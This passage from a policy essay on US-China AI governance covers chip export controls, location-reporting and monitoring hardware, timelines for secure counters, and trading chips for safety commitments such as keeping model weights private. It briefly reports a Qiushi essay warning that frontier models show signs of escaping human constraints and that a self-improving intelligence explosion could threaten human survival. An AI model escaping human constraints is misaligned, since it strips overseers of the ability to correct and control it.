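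Washington also cannot use American chips to monitor Chinese developers if it denies China those chips. If the export controls worked perfectly, all of China's AI computing would eventually run on hardware that no American company had designed.

American attempts to add controls to chips unilaterally can widen the split. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had a "back door", but the episode gave Beijing another reason to favour Huawei. Both governments might trust an open design more, because their own engineers could inspect it. Open designs already exist for the security component, and some researchers recommend them for the supervising processor.

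Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Epoch AI expects China to have its own production-ready EUV machine sometime after 2030, so counters could become widespread just as China becomes able to make advanced chips without foreign equipment.

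### What each side would have to give up

Chinese and American warnings about AI increasingly resemble each other. In November 2026, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

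The essay weakens the American claim that Beijing would never take such risks seriously. But it does not commit any ministry to slow down, and Beijing can also cite the danger to win support for international institutions it leads.

The two countries also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from criminals and terrorists. Participants in the Tsinghua dialogue said they shared a concern that AI could be used to make biological weapons, and Bessent wants to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The surest way to do that is to keep a model's weights private, as the leading American companies mostly do. To do the same, Chinese developers would have to give up the open-weight releases that have won them users around the world, so Beijing would probably want something substantial in return, such as access to better chips.

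Selling China better chips in return for safety commitments would test whether the rivalry makes cooperation look like surrender. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a symbolic declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never happen, Senator Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a betrayal of the United States", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Much of that anger was about Putin's presence and the war in Ukraine, but a president who made the chip deal would give critics a stronger case, especially if inspectors could not yet verify that China was keeping its commitments.
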